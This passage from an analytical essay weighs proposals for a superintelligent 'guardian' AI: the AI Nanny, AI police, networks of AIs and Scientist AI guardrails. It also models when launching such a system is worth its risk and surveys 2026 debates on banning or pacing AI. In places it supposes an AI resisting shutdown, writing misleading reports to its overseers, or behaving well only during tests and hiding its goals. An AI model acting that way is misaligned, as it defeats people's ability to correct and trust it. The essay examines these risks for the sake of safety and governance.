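Defenders can reply that an aligned guardian would treat lost privacy and lost self-government as harms, and would watch people only when they gained more in safety than they lost in privacy. This would be a good answer if everyone agreed on how to balance safety against privacy, and people would then have to worry only about the guardian's mistakes.

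But people disagree, and sometimes no choice satisfies a majority. Suppose a guardian could watch people strictly, lightly or not at all, and the world is divided into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about terrorism | Strict | Light | None |
| Moderate | Light | None | Strict |
| Opposed to surveillance, but wants any surveillance to work | None | Strict | Light |

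Suppose two-thirds of people prefer strict surveillance to light, two-thirds prefer light to none, and two-thirds prefer none to strict. Whatever the guardian chooses, a majority would rather have something else. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. Asking people how strongly they feel might settle the choice, but they would have a reason to exaggerate.

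The guardian could let each region choose its own rules, so that people who hate surveillance could live somewhere without it. This would work for many disputes, such as whether to allow gambling. It would work much less well for the dangers the guardian is mainly there to prevent, because a plague released in an unwatched region could kill people in all the others.

In 2004, Yudkowsky suggested giving a superintelligence the goal of coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster and had matured together for longer. A guardian with this goal would treat people's present opinions as evidence of what they want, and would keep improving its understanding. One could argue that a good future under a superintelligence requires such a guardian, along with a guarantee, which nobody knows how to provide, that it will never put its own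 power ahead of people's wishes.

People also couldn't check the guardian's conclusions, because they don't know what they would want if they were wiser. A guardian could defend almost any policy by claiming that wiser people would want it. Remaining in charge may also be one of the things people want most. If so, even a gentle, well-meaning takeover would deny them something important, however safe and comfortable they were. A guardian that understood this would probably interfere as little as possible, but it would still have to decide which risks were serious enough to justify interfering.

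An aligned guardian wouldn't impose a loss of freedom that almost everybody thought too great, unless it made a mistake. When people disagree about whether a loss is too great, the guardian's alignment doesn't determine whose view should win.

### A guardian that follows orders

An intent-aligned guardian's treatment of people would depend on what its controllers wanted. *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk* (Stein-Perlman, 2021) divides success into three parts. Humanity must survive until it has powerful AI, the AI must do what its controllers want, and they must use it well. If each part has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 51%. Solving alignment completely would raise this only to 64%.

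Stein-Perlman no longer endorses the post, but several of the failures it lists are easy to imagine. Well-meaning controllers might order something irreversible before asking the AI about the consequences. A group of states might be unable to agree on any orders, or a discontented faction might seize the system.

He also worried that controllers would aim too low, and might gladly accept ten billion years of utopia on Earth in return for never using resources outside the solar system. He thought wiser people would probably see this bargain as the greatest catastrophe ever, because of all the good that could have existed elsewhere. Readers who would be content with ten billion wonderful years won't share this worry. One commenter also doubted that people would settle for Earth, since most visions of the future include expansion into space.

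People who control AI for selfish ends are a more immediate danger. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green's *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019) considers selling alignment tools to every AI developer. This would make an AI less likely to escape control, but a buyer could use the same tools to give an AI a dangerous, selfish goal. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges that rapid progress would bring, and argues that people can't always leave such challenges for future AI to solve.

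A dictator with an obedient guardian would be more secure than any in history. No general could overthrow him, and the guardian might go on enforcing his wishes after he died. His subjects would have no say over their future, though they would have a good chance of survival because the guardian would still protect them from asteroids and probably from plagues.

### Correction and capture

Any method for correcting a guardian can also be used to capture it. If three officials can change its goals, a would-be dictator can kidnap or bribe them. If nobody can change its goals, this kind of capture is impossible, but so is fixing a mistake.

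Goertzel discusses both dangers. He accepts that the developers might secretly program the guardian to obey only them, but thinks they would have a good reason not to, since anyone who suspected them might torture them for the password. This isn't very reassuring, because suspicious people might torture them even if there were no password. He also suggests an open, democratic and international development process, which seems more useful. He responds only with "Oops" to the possibility that somebody finds a fatal flaw after the guardian is running and nobody can undo it.

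One compromise is to require several people to agree before anyone can change the guardian's goals. Suppose nine people hold keys, and each has a 10% chance of falling under a would-be dictator's control. If the guardian develops a fault, each has an 80% chance of recognising it and voting to fix it. Suppose also that the key holders succeed or fail independently. These numbers are invented.

| Keys needed | Chance that the dictator gets enough keys | Chance that the council fixes a fault |
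|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 98% |
| 9 | One in a billion | 13% |

If the key holders are independent, a simple majority makes capture very unlikely and correction very likely, which almost removes the dilemma. But they may not be independent. If there is a 5% chance that one government takes over the whole council, the risk of capture is about 5% even when all nine must agree. The key holders might also all miss a fault because they relied on the same misleading report, perhaps one that the guardian wrote.

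A compulsory delay would help against a sudden coup. If every change had to wait a year, others would have time to object or rescue the council. But a fault would also last another year, and the arrangement works only if the guardian lets people correct it.

### Four ways to limit a guardian

Some researchers have proposed systems that are less powerful than a full guardian or have a narrower job. Each gives up some protection to make a particular kind of failure less likely.

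| Proposal | Protection given up | Failure that becomes less likely | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | Defence against threats that only a far more intelligent AI could handle | Drift through repeated self-improvement | A permanent mistake in its goals |
| AI police | Inventing vaccines and dealing with unfamiliar dangers | A takeover by the guardian itself | Capture by the people who run it |
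| Network of AIs | Fast, united action | One faulty AI ruling everybody | War, collusion or a sudden attack by one member |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Any action against people who don't use it | A guardian with hidden aims of its own | Somebody switching it off or never installing it |

### The AI Nanny

Goertzel's AI Nanny would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, a modest gap by the standards of some predictions. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. Besides preventing dangerous technologies, it would help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of food and housing. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also have to listen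 to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals.

Goertzel's proposed guardian would have to give up control of the world within 200 years. He compares it to a nanny who leaves when the children have grown up. He calls the idea "odious", but he says the same of government and thinks we need both.

The time limit would save less freedom than it seems. Two hundred years is about eight generations, so most people who lived under the Nanny would never live without it. When its term ended, the Nanny would hand power to a more intelligent AI rather than back to people. Goertzel suggests that if nobody had worked out how to build a safe successor by then, people might run the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny that would prevent dramatically superhuman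 AI forever, which would make the loss of freedom permanent.

The benefit could still be large. If the Nanny were as reliable as the better guardian in the survival model, it would cut the chance of catastrophe over 200 years from 18% without a guardian to about 4%. The ban on unpopular actions would also prevent some abuses, but it would protect majorities much better than minorities, because the Nanny could still do something that 30% of people found intolerable.

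According to Turchin and colleagues, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked on AI safety, objected that making an AI Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. If so, the Nanny wouldn't give people more time to solve those problems, because they would have to solve most of them before switching it on.

In his 2011 article, Goertzel had already rejected as "wholly implausible" the stronger claim that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AI that kept its friendly goals. Keeping goals stable while an AI redesigns itself raises difficult philosophical and technical problems, and nobody can be sure what something far more intelligent than its makers will do. He thought building a Nanny would be just a very large and difficult engineering project.

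Goertzel is probably right that the Nanny would be easier to build, since it avoids radical self-improvement. But that doesn't answer Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection. The builders would still have to describe what people value, get those goals into the machine and make sure it understood them. Goertzel expected advanced AI to have explicit goals written by its programmers. He conceded that turning an AI into a Nanny might be harder if its designers didn't understand its internal workings very well, as with a close copy of a human brain. The designers of today's leading systems don't understand their internal workings very well either.

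He was also too quick to dismiss the argument that almost any AI would seek power. He thought it applied mainly to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, and the Nanny would have none. But an AI without rivals could still have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

### AI police and networks of AIs

Turchin and colleagues describe several guardians that are simpler than Goertzel's. The simplest is a surveillance system without much intelligence that would enforce a worldwide ban on self-improving AI. A more advanced one, AI police, would be a group of narrow AIs, each good at a limited task, that looked for dangerous AI projects and other threats. One AI might monitor purchases of computer chips and another electricity use.

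Such a system would be much less likely to develop plans of its own. It would also be less useful in an emergency, since it couldn't invent a vaccine or recognise a weapon unlike anything in its data. People would have to make most of the difficult decisions.

But AI police might restrict freedom just as much as a superintelligent guardian would. A narrow system would be less able to identify terrorists from a few clues, so it might need more cameras and data to catch the same number, and it would probably raise more false alarms. Its human controllers would also have the most complete surveillance system ever built, which they could use against their political opponents.

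Setting up an AI Nanny would be dangerous too. Turchin and colleagues think it might require a world government, which is unlikely to appear peacefully in present conditions. One country might gain enough military power to impose one, or a terrible accident might persuade most countries to cooperate. They warn that if a country set out to build an AI to take over the world, others might launch a nuclear strike to stop it. A country that planned to police the world with narrow AI might provoke a similar response.

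Another suggestion is an "AI king", a computer copy of a human mind that runs much faster than a brain and governs the world. It would have human values, but only those of the person whose mind was copied.

In a network of AIs, many powerful systems would watch each other and stop a dangerous member before the harm spread. No single AI would be in charge. Since the members would have different goals, a mistake in one wouldn't decide everybody's future. An attacker would also have to capture many of them to control the network.

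Suppose there are 20 AIs, each with an independent 5% chance of having dangerous goals. There is a 64% chance that at least one is dangerous, but only about a one in two billion chance that most of them are. So the network's value depends on whether the good majority could stop a bad member in time. They could probably stop one that tried to gain power slowly, but they might be too late to stop one that released a lethal virus on its first day. But if every developer used the same flawed training method, most of the AIs might be dangerous.

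Turchin and colleagues leave open whether a network would be stable. It could break down into war, or one AI could become a dictator. The members might also cooperate so well that they acted as a single agency. That would be good for security but would bring back the problem of a single ruler whom nobody could replace.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the least intrusive proposal, a Scientist AI that would explain the world without trying to change it. It would estimate the probability that a statement is true by considering many theories that might explain its data and giving more weight to simple ones that fit well. It would have no goals in the world and no memory from one question to the next.

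Even a system that only answers questions can affect events. If it predicted that a bank would fail, customers might withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. To avoid this, people could ask it what would happen if nobody saw its answer. A second copy of the system could then judge whether releasing the answer would do harm.

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would check the proposed actions of another AI, such as a guardian. It would consider the reasonable interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that an action would break the rule under at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability was too high. For example, it might reject a plan that would stop a terrorist by cutting off a hospital's electricity.

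The acceptable probability would have to be tiny. Suppose the guardrail allowed any action with up to a one-in-a-million chance of causing an existential catastrophe. A guardian that took 1,000 actions a year at that limit would create a hazard of about 0.1% a year, slightly above the 0.09% break-even rate in the survival model.

A Scientist AI would restrict people's freedom very little, but by itself it would give them little protection. It couldn't deflect an asteroid, arrest a terrorist or stop a company that refused to use it. Somebody could also turn it into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into it. Bengio and colleagues accept that humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one, and they hope Scientist AI could help researchers find out whether anyone can build one safely. They also say more research is needed to establish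 whether a guardrail could guarantee safety, especially if the agent it checks hides its goals.

Combining a guardian with this guardrail would restore some of the lost protection, but it would also bring back the problem of disagreement. People interpret "do no harm" in many reasonable ways, and almost any forceful action violates at least one of them. Quarantining a city might save the world from a plague, but it would violate somebody's idea of freedom. If one objection were enough for a veto, the guardrail would block the quarantine, but if the designers set a higher threshold, they would be deciding how much the objectors' freedom should count.

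## Is it worth trying to build a guardian if the attempt may go wrong?

Anyone who tries to build a full guardian, an AI Nanny or a network of AIs may end up building an unaligned superintelligence instead.

### The break-even rule

Let A be the value of the future with an aligned guardian, U its value with an unaligned superintelligence in charge, and N its value if nobody tries. If an attempt produces an aligned guardian with probability p and an unaligned superintelligence otherwise, its expected value is pA + (1 − p)U. As long as A is greater than U, trying is better than not trying when

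p > (N − U)/(A − U).

In the invented example near the start, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 100 years was 90% with an aligned guardian, 5% with an unaligned superintelligence and 74% if nobody ever built one. A failed attempt therefore lowers the chance by 69 percentage points compared with never building one, and the difference between success and failure is 85 points. The attempt improves that chance only if the probability of alignment is above 69/85, or about 81%.

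An attempt might also fail harmlessly by producing nothing. Ignoring the wasted money, that leaves the world where it was, so it doesn't change the rule. The relevant probability is the chance of alignment if the project does produce a superintelligence.

The threshold moves a lot when N changes. In this table, A is still 90% and U is still 5%.

| What happens if nobody tries now | N | Probability of alignment needed |
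|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligence | 74% | 81% |
| Many AIs exist, with none in charge | 61% | 66% |
| There is a 50% chance that somebody else builds an unaligned superintelligence, and otherwise nobody builds one | 39.5% | 41% |
| Somebody tries to build the same guardian in 20 years, with a 95% chance of success (and a hazard of 0.3% a year until then) | 83% | 92% |

The third row shows the reasoning behind an arms race. A laboratory that expects a reckless rival to go ahead can justify an attempt that will probably fail. If the rival reasons the same way, both will make the attempt.

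The chance of alignment that an attempt needs also depends on the time horizon. In the survival model, humanity's chance of lasting 100 years was 90% without a guardian and 98% with the better one. If U is 5%, an attempt needs at least a 91% chance of alignment. Over 1,000 years, the survival chances were 37% and 82%, and the threshold falls to 42% because the hazards that the guardian removes have longer to add up. The threshold is also lower if failure is less deadly. With Greenblatt's guess of a 25% chance of extinction after an AI takeover, U is 75% and the 100-year threshold falls from 91% to 65%, though this counts only survival.

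### How long should the builders wait?

The last row of the table assumes that waiting makes an attempt safer. Bostrom mentions Binder's minimalist timing model (2021), which compares the state risk that builds up during the wait with the transition risk of switching the system on.

Suppose the background hazard rate is h, and that the transition risk R falls by a fraction g each year as safety research advances. Suppose also that a successful launch ends all danger. If people launch after t years, humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

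e^(−ht) × (1 − R).

Waiting a little longer has a cost and a benefit. Over a year, the cost is about h(1 − R), because a catastrophe may arrive before a launch that would have gone well. The benefit is about gR, the fall in the transition risk. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

gR = h(1 − R), which gives R = h/(h + g).

If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year without a guardian, and the risk that launching one wipes out humanity falls by 10% a year, people should launch when that second risk reaches about 1%. If it starts at 20%, that takes about 30 years. Waiting until then gives humanity a 96% chance of surviving, compared with 80% if people launch at once.

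A real guardian would leave some residual hazard, k. To maximize the expected time before a catastrophe, people should launch it when the transition risk, R, falls to (h − k)/(h + g). For the better guardian in the survival model, k was 0.02% a year, so they should wait until the transition risk is about 0.8%. If k is as large as h, they should never launch.

In the model, the slower safety research progresses, the more risk is worth accepting. If the transition risk falls by only 1% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 9%, because further waiting achieves so little. If safety research achieves nothing, launching is the best choice in the original model however dangerous the system is, because a constant background hazard will eventually destroy humanity anyway. But people can lower the background hazard in other ways, such as better disease monitoring and arms control, which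 a model with a constant h leaves out.

### Why self-interested actors would launch too early

A government that fears nuclear attack might face a 1% chance of destruction each year, even if the hazard for humanity as a whole is only 0.1%. If it cares only about its own survival, it will set h at 1% and launch the guardian when the transition risk falls to 9%. If that risk starts at 20%, the government waits about eight years instead of 30. By protecting itself this way, it lowers humanity's chance of surviving from 96% to 90%.

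Companies have a similar problem, because their founders would collect much of the profit and glory from a success while eight billion people would share the losses from a failure. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, points out that the decision may fall to a few political leaders or chief executives whose careers suggest unusually little fear of existential risk. Even cautious leaders might feel forced to go ahead because of their rivals.

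This means safety research can backfire. Suppose the transition risk is 12%, and the government above is waiting for it to fall to 9%. A new technique cuts the risk to 8%, so the government launches immediately. Without the technique, other countries would have had nearly three more years to negotiate a treaty that might have delayed the launch until the risk was 1%. Safety research is still worth doing, but it would do more good alongside an agreement about when anyone may launch.

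### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

If the average person has 40 years left to live, their risk of dying is about 2.5% a year, far above any plausible figure for humanity's annual risk of extinction. A person who cared only about living longer would therefore accept a much larger transition risk than humanity should.

Bostrom works out how much larger in his 2026 paper. He supposes that an aligned superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at about 0.07% a year, as it is for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching now has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

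(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%.

Most of that tolerance comes from the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people already expect, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 67%.

Bostrom has told a critic that the model is meant to show only that life expectancy goes up if the risk is below 97%, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". The model leaves out many things that matter, such as how the benefits are shared.

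Launching now or never aren't the only choices, so he also calculates how long to wait. His formula is the same as the one for a guardian with a residual hazard, except that h and k are now a person's own death rates before and after the launch. It gives these waits:

| How fast the transition risk falls | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | None | None | 14 years |
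| 10% a year | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% a year | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

When the risk starts at 50%, the longest wait in the table comes with the middle rate of progress. If research is very slow, too many people die waiting for a small improvement, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. In the 10% row, people wait nine years and still accept a 19% chance that the launch kills everyone.

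The best launch date also depends on who is choosing. If the risk falls by 10% a year, somebody with ten years left to live should launch when the risk reaches 48%, while somebody with 55 years left should wait until it falls to 14%. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off would probably favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

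He then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system capable enough to release but before they release it, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. He expects the easy improvements to run out after weeks or months of very rapid progress and perhaps another year of fairly fast progress. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

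In one version of the model, the developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and they test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. They launch early if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This is better than fixing a date in advance, but in the model a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail a test. An AI that behaved well only during tests would pass them, so the developers would launch it sooner.

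### Growiec and Prettner's much more cautious planner

*The Economics of p(doom)* examines a similar question about wealth instead of long life. A planner who wants the best for humanity can choose an economy that grows by 1.75% a year with no risk from AI, or let an AI run everything. Under the AI, consumption might grow by 30% a year, but there is some probability that the AI is misaligned and kills everybody at once. The planner discounts the future by 3% a year.

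The largest risk the planner would accept depends enormously on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| θ | Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which fit most studies of individual behaviour. Their text gives the probability for θ = 1.5 as 0.0028%, but the correct figure is 0.28%. Their table lists it as 0.0028, and recalculating the model gives the same result.

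Above θ = 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, so the benefit of extra wealth depends on how close people already are to that ceiling. The published results imply that the model sets today's consumption at about 47,000 times the level at which life is barely worth living. At θ = 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the greatest possible wellbeing, so even infinite wealth could add only about half a percent. If today's consumption were 100 times that minimum instead, the planner would accept a risk of about 6%. The direction of the result is convincing, but the tiny percentages depend heavily on the assumed level of today's consumption, which is hard to justify.

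The model also covers an AI that starts out aligned and goes wrong later, as a drifting guardian would. At θ = 1.5, the planner would accept an AI that was certain to cause extinction only if the extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If extinction might come after 50 years, the planner would accept a probability of up to about 1.2%. That is more than four times the limit for immediate extinction, because at a 3% discount rate a loss 50 years away counts for less than a quarter as much as the same loss today. Someone who cared equally about people in every century wouldn't discount the later loss.

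The economist Charles Jones (2024) studied a planner who chooses how long to run an AI that boosts growth but carries the same risk of extinction each year. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time again depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people consume more.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% annual risk of extinction, and people start out valuing a year of life at six times a year's consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction then equals the gain from a 10% rise in consumption. At θ = 1, that takes 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive but carries a 33% total risk of extinction. At θ = 2, they should stop after about four and a half years,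 when the total risk has reached 4%.

### Three assumptions behind the gap

One careful model suggests a limit of 97% and another suggests 0.28%. The two models are based on different values, and neither contains an obvious mathematical error that would explain the difference.

Part of the gap comes from how quickly extra benefits lose value. Bostrom allows for this with a figure from health economics, which makes a life 35 times as long worth only about 14 times as much. In the simple choice between now and never, this figure lowers the limit from 97% to about 93%. If someone thought 1,400 years would be only twice as good as 40, the limit would be 50%.

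Whether the benefits include longer life matters more. Growiec and Prettner's planner can gain only consumption, and extra consumption is worth less and less to someone who already has plenty. An extra decade of healthy life may be worth nearly as much as the one before. Jones found that if AI also lowered death rates, the planner should tolerate a much larger total risk. So a person who expects a guardian to prevent plagues and wars but not to cure ageing has no reason to accept a risk anywhere near 97%.

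The remaining assumption in Bostrom's 2026 calculation is that only people who have already been born count. In a 2003 paper, he counted all possible future people and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk.

Even a modest concern for future generations changes the newer result. Suppose the transition risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. People who care only about their own lives would wait nine years and launch at a risk of 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect future generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%.

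### Häggström's criticism and Bostrom's replies

Häggström objects to the narrow focus on people alive today in *Full speed ahead*, and he calls Bostrom's explanation of it "a kind of deniability clause". If anyone attacks the reckless conclusions, Bostrom can say they follow from counting only people alive today and aren't his recommendations. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if a disaster might happen before they publish the second half of the analysis.

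He also thinks the calculation misrepresents the people it does count. Many of them care about their descendants or humanity's survival, not just how long and how pleasantly they live. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Overruling that preference because people were confused about their own interests would be paternalism on a terrifying scale.

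He proposes informed consent instead. He concedes that requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Informed consent fits the medical comparison better than Bostrom's own argument does, because a heart patient decides whether to have the operation, whereas a few developers would be deciding for eight billion people without asking them.

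Bostrom has replied to objections like these that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as a complete account of morality. He says this approach may be one part of a more plausible view, and he thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He also says that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future. That is true, but spending little on future generations is very different from accepting a large chance that there won't be any.

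Another objection arises from a footnote in which Bostrom treats the probability of doom as the expected share of the population that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most of us would find the second option monstrous, and the first is arguably worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have children. Bostrom answers that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even when the numbers match. Perhaps it is, but developers who knew the odds and launched anyway would be doing more than letting technology advance.

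### Banning, pacing and building

The public argument about superintelligence depends on the same quantities, though it is mostly not about guardians. The table shows what each position must assume.

| Position | Chance that an attempt is aligned | Danger while waiting | If one side holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Too low, and unlikely to rise enough soon | Low enough to bear for decades | Governments can stop the others |
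| Pace | Too low now, but rising | Low enough to bear for months or years | The others slow down too, or the leader has time to spare |
| Build | High enough already, or waiting won't raise it | High, especially from rivals | The others carry on |

In September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, adds that the bill would pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was running. Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison. When Landes wrote, after the November elections, the bill and its companion in the House were still in committee. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While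 We Still Can*, also calls for prohibition now, before another warning shot.

Sanders has cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10–20% chance of wiping out humanity. If we treat that as the chance that an attempt goes wrong, p is between 80% and 90%. That range includes the 81% threshold for a world that never builds superintelligence, so the estimate alone doesn't settle whether to try. The case for holding back is much stronger if a later attempt would be safer, as in the last row of the first table, but a permanent ban rules out later attempts too. Supporters of the ban need to believe that the other dangers are small or will shrink, or that a future Congress could repeal the ban if those dangers grew.

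Bostrom lists many ways for a ban or pause to backfire. Development might move in secret to less cooperative countries or into exempt military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a ban, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. Enforcement might require controls that make the world more totalitarian, and a short pause might become permanent. All of these are plausible, but he gives no probabilities for them, and racing ahead can also lead to secrecy and military control. He finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses the time its lead gives it to take extra precautions, although he thinks any lead today is only a few months.

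The US government is closest to the building position. Landes describes an administration that treats advanced AI as a competition with China and relies on voluntary commitments from companies. Racing makes sense if China would build superintelligence anyway and an American one is more likely to be aligned. The race row of the first table then applies, and an attempt needs only a 41% chance of alignment to be worthwhile. But racing leaves less time for safety work. If it cut that chance from 60% to 40%, the attempt would no longer be worthwhile, even if China would build superintelligence anyway.

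Much therefore depends on whether superintelligence is inevitable. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, urged the industry in November 2026 to rethink the assumption that it is. If governments could keep everyone from building it, the relevant threshold would go back up from 41% to 81%.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved towards pacing AI development. Häggström criticised his earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, for insisting there was no alternative to pushing ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. That month, in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed similar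 calls at the United Nations but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei has also proposed legislation to slow development, but critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) say it would still allow dangerous progress.

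How much a six-week delay helps depends on how fast safety research is moving. If the transition risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the delay lowers it only to about 19.8%. If researchers are in the middle of the burst of progress that Bostrom expects, and the risk is halving every six months, it falls to 17%. Competitors who keep going could cancel out either gain, so a company acting alone has little control over the pace.

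On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with safeguards required before systems cross each new threshold. They argue that even an AI designed to follow instructions could become hard to control once people no longer understood its decisions. The limits would divide one large transition risk into several smaller ones, and people could stop if an early step went badly. A strict limit would also prevent anyone from building a guardian powerful enough to do everything a guardian is meant to do, at least until the limit was raised.
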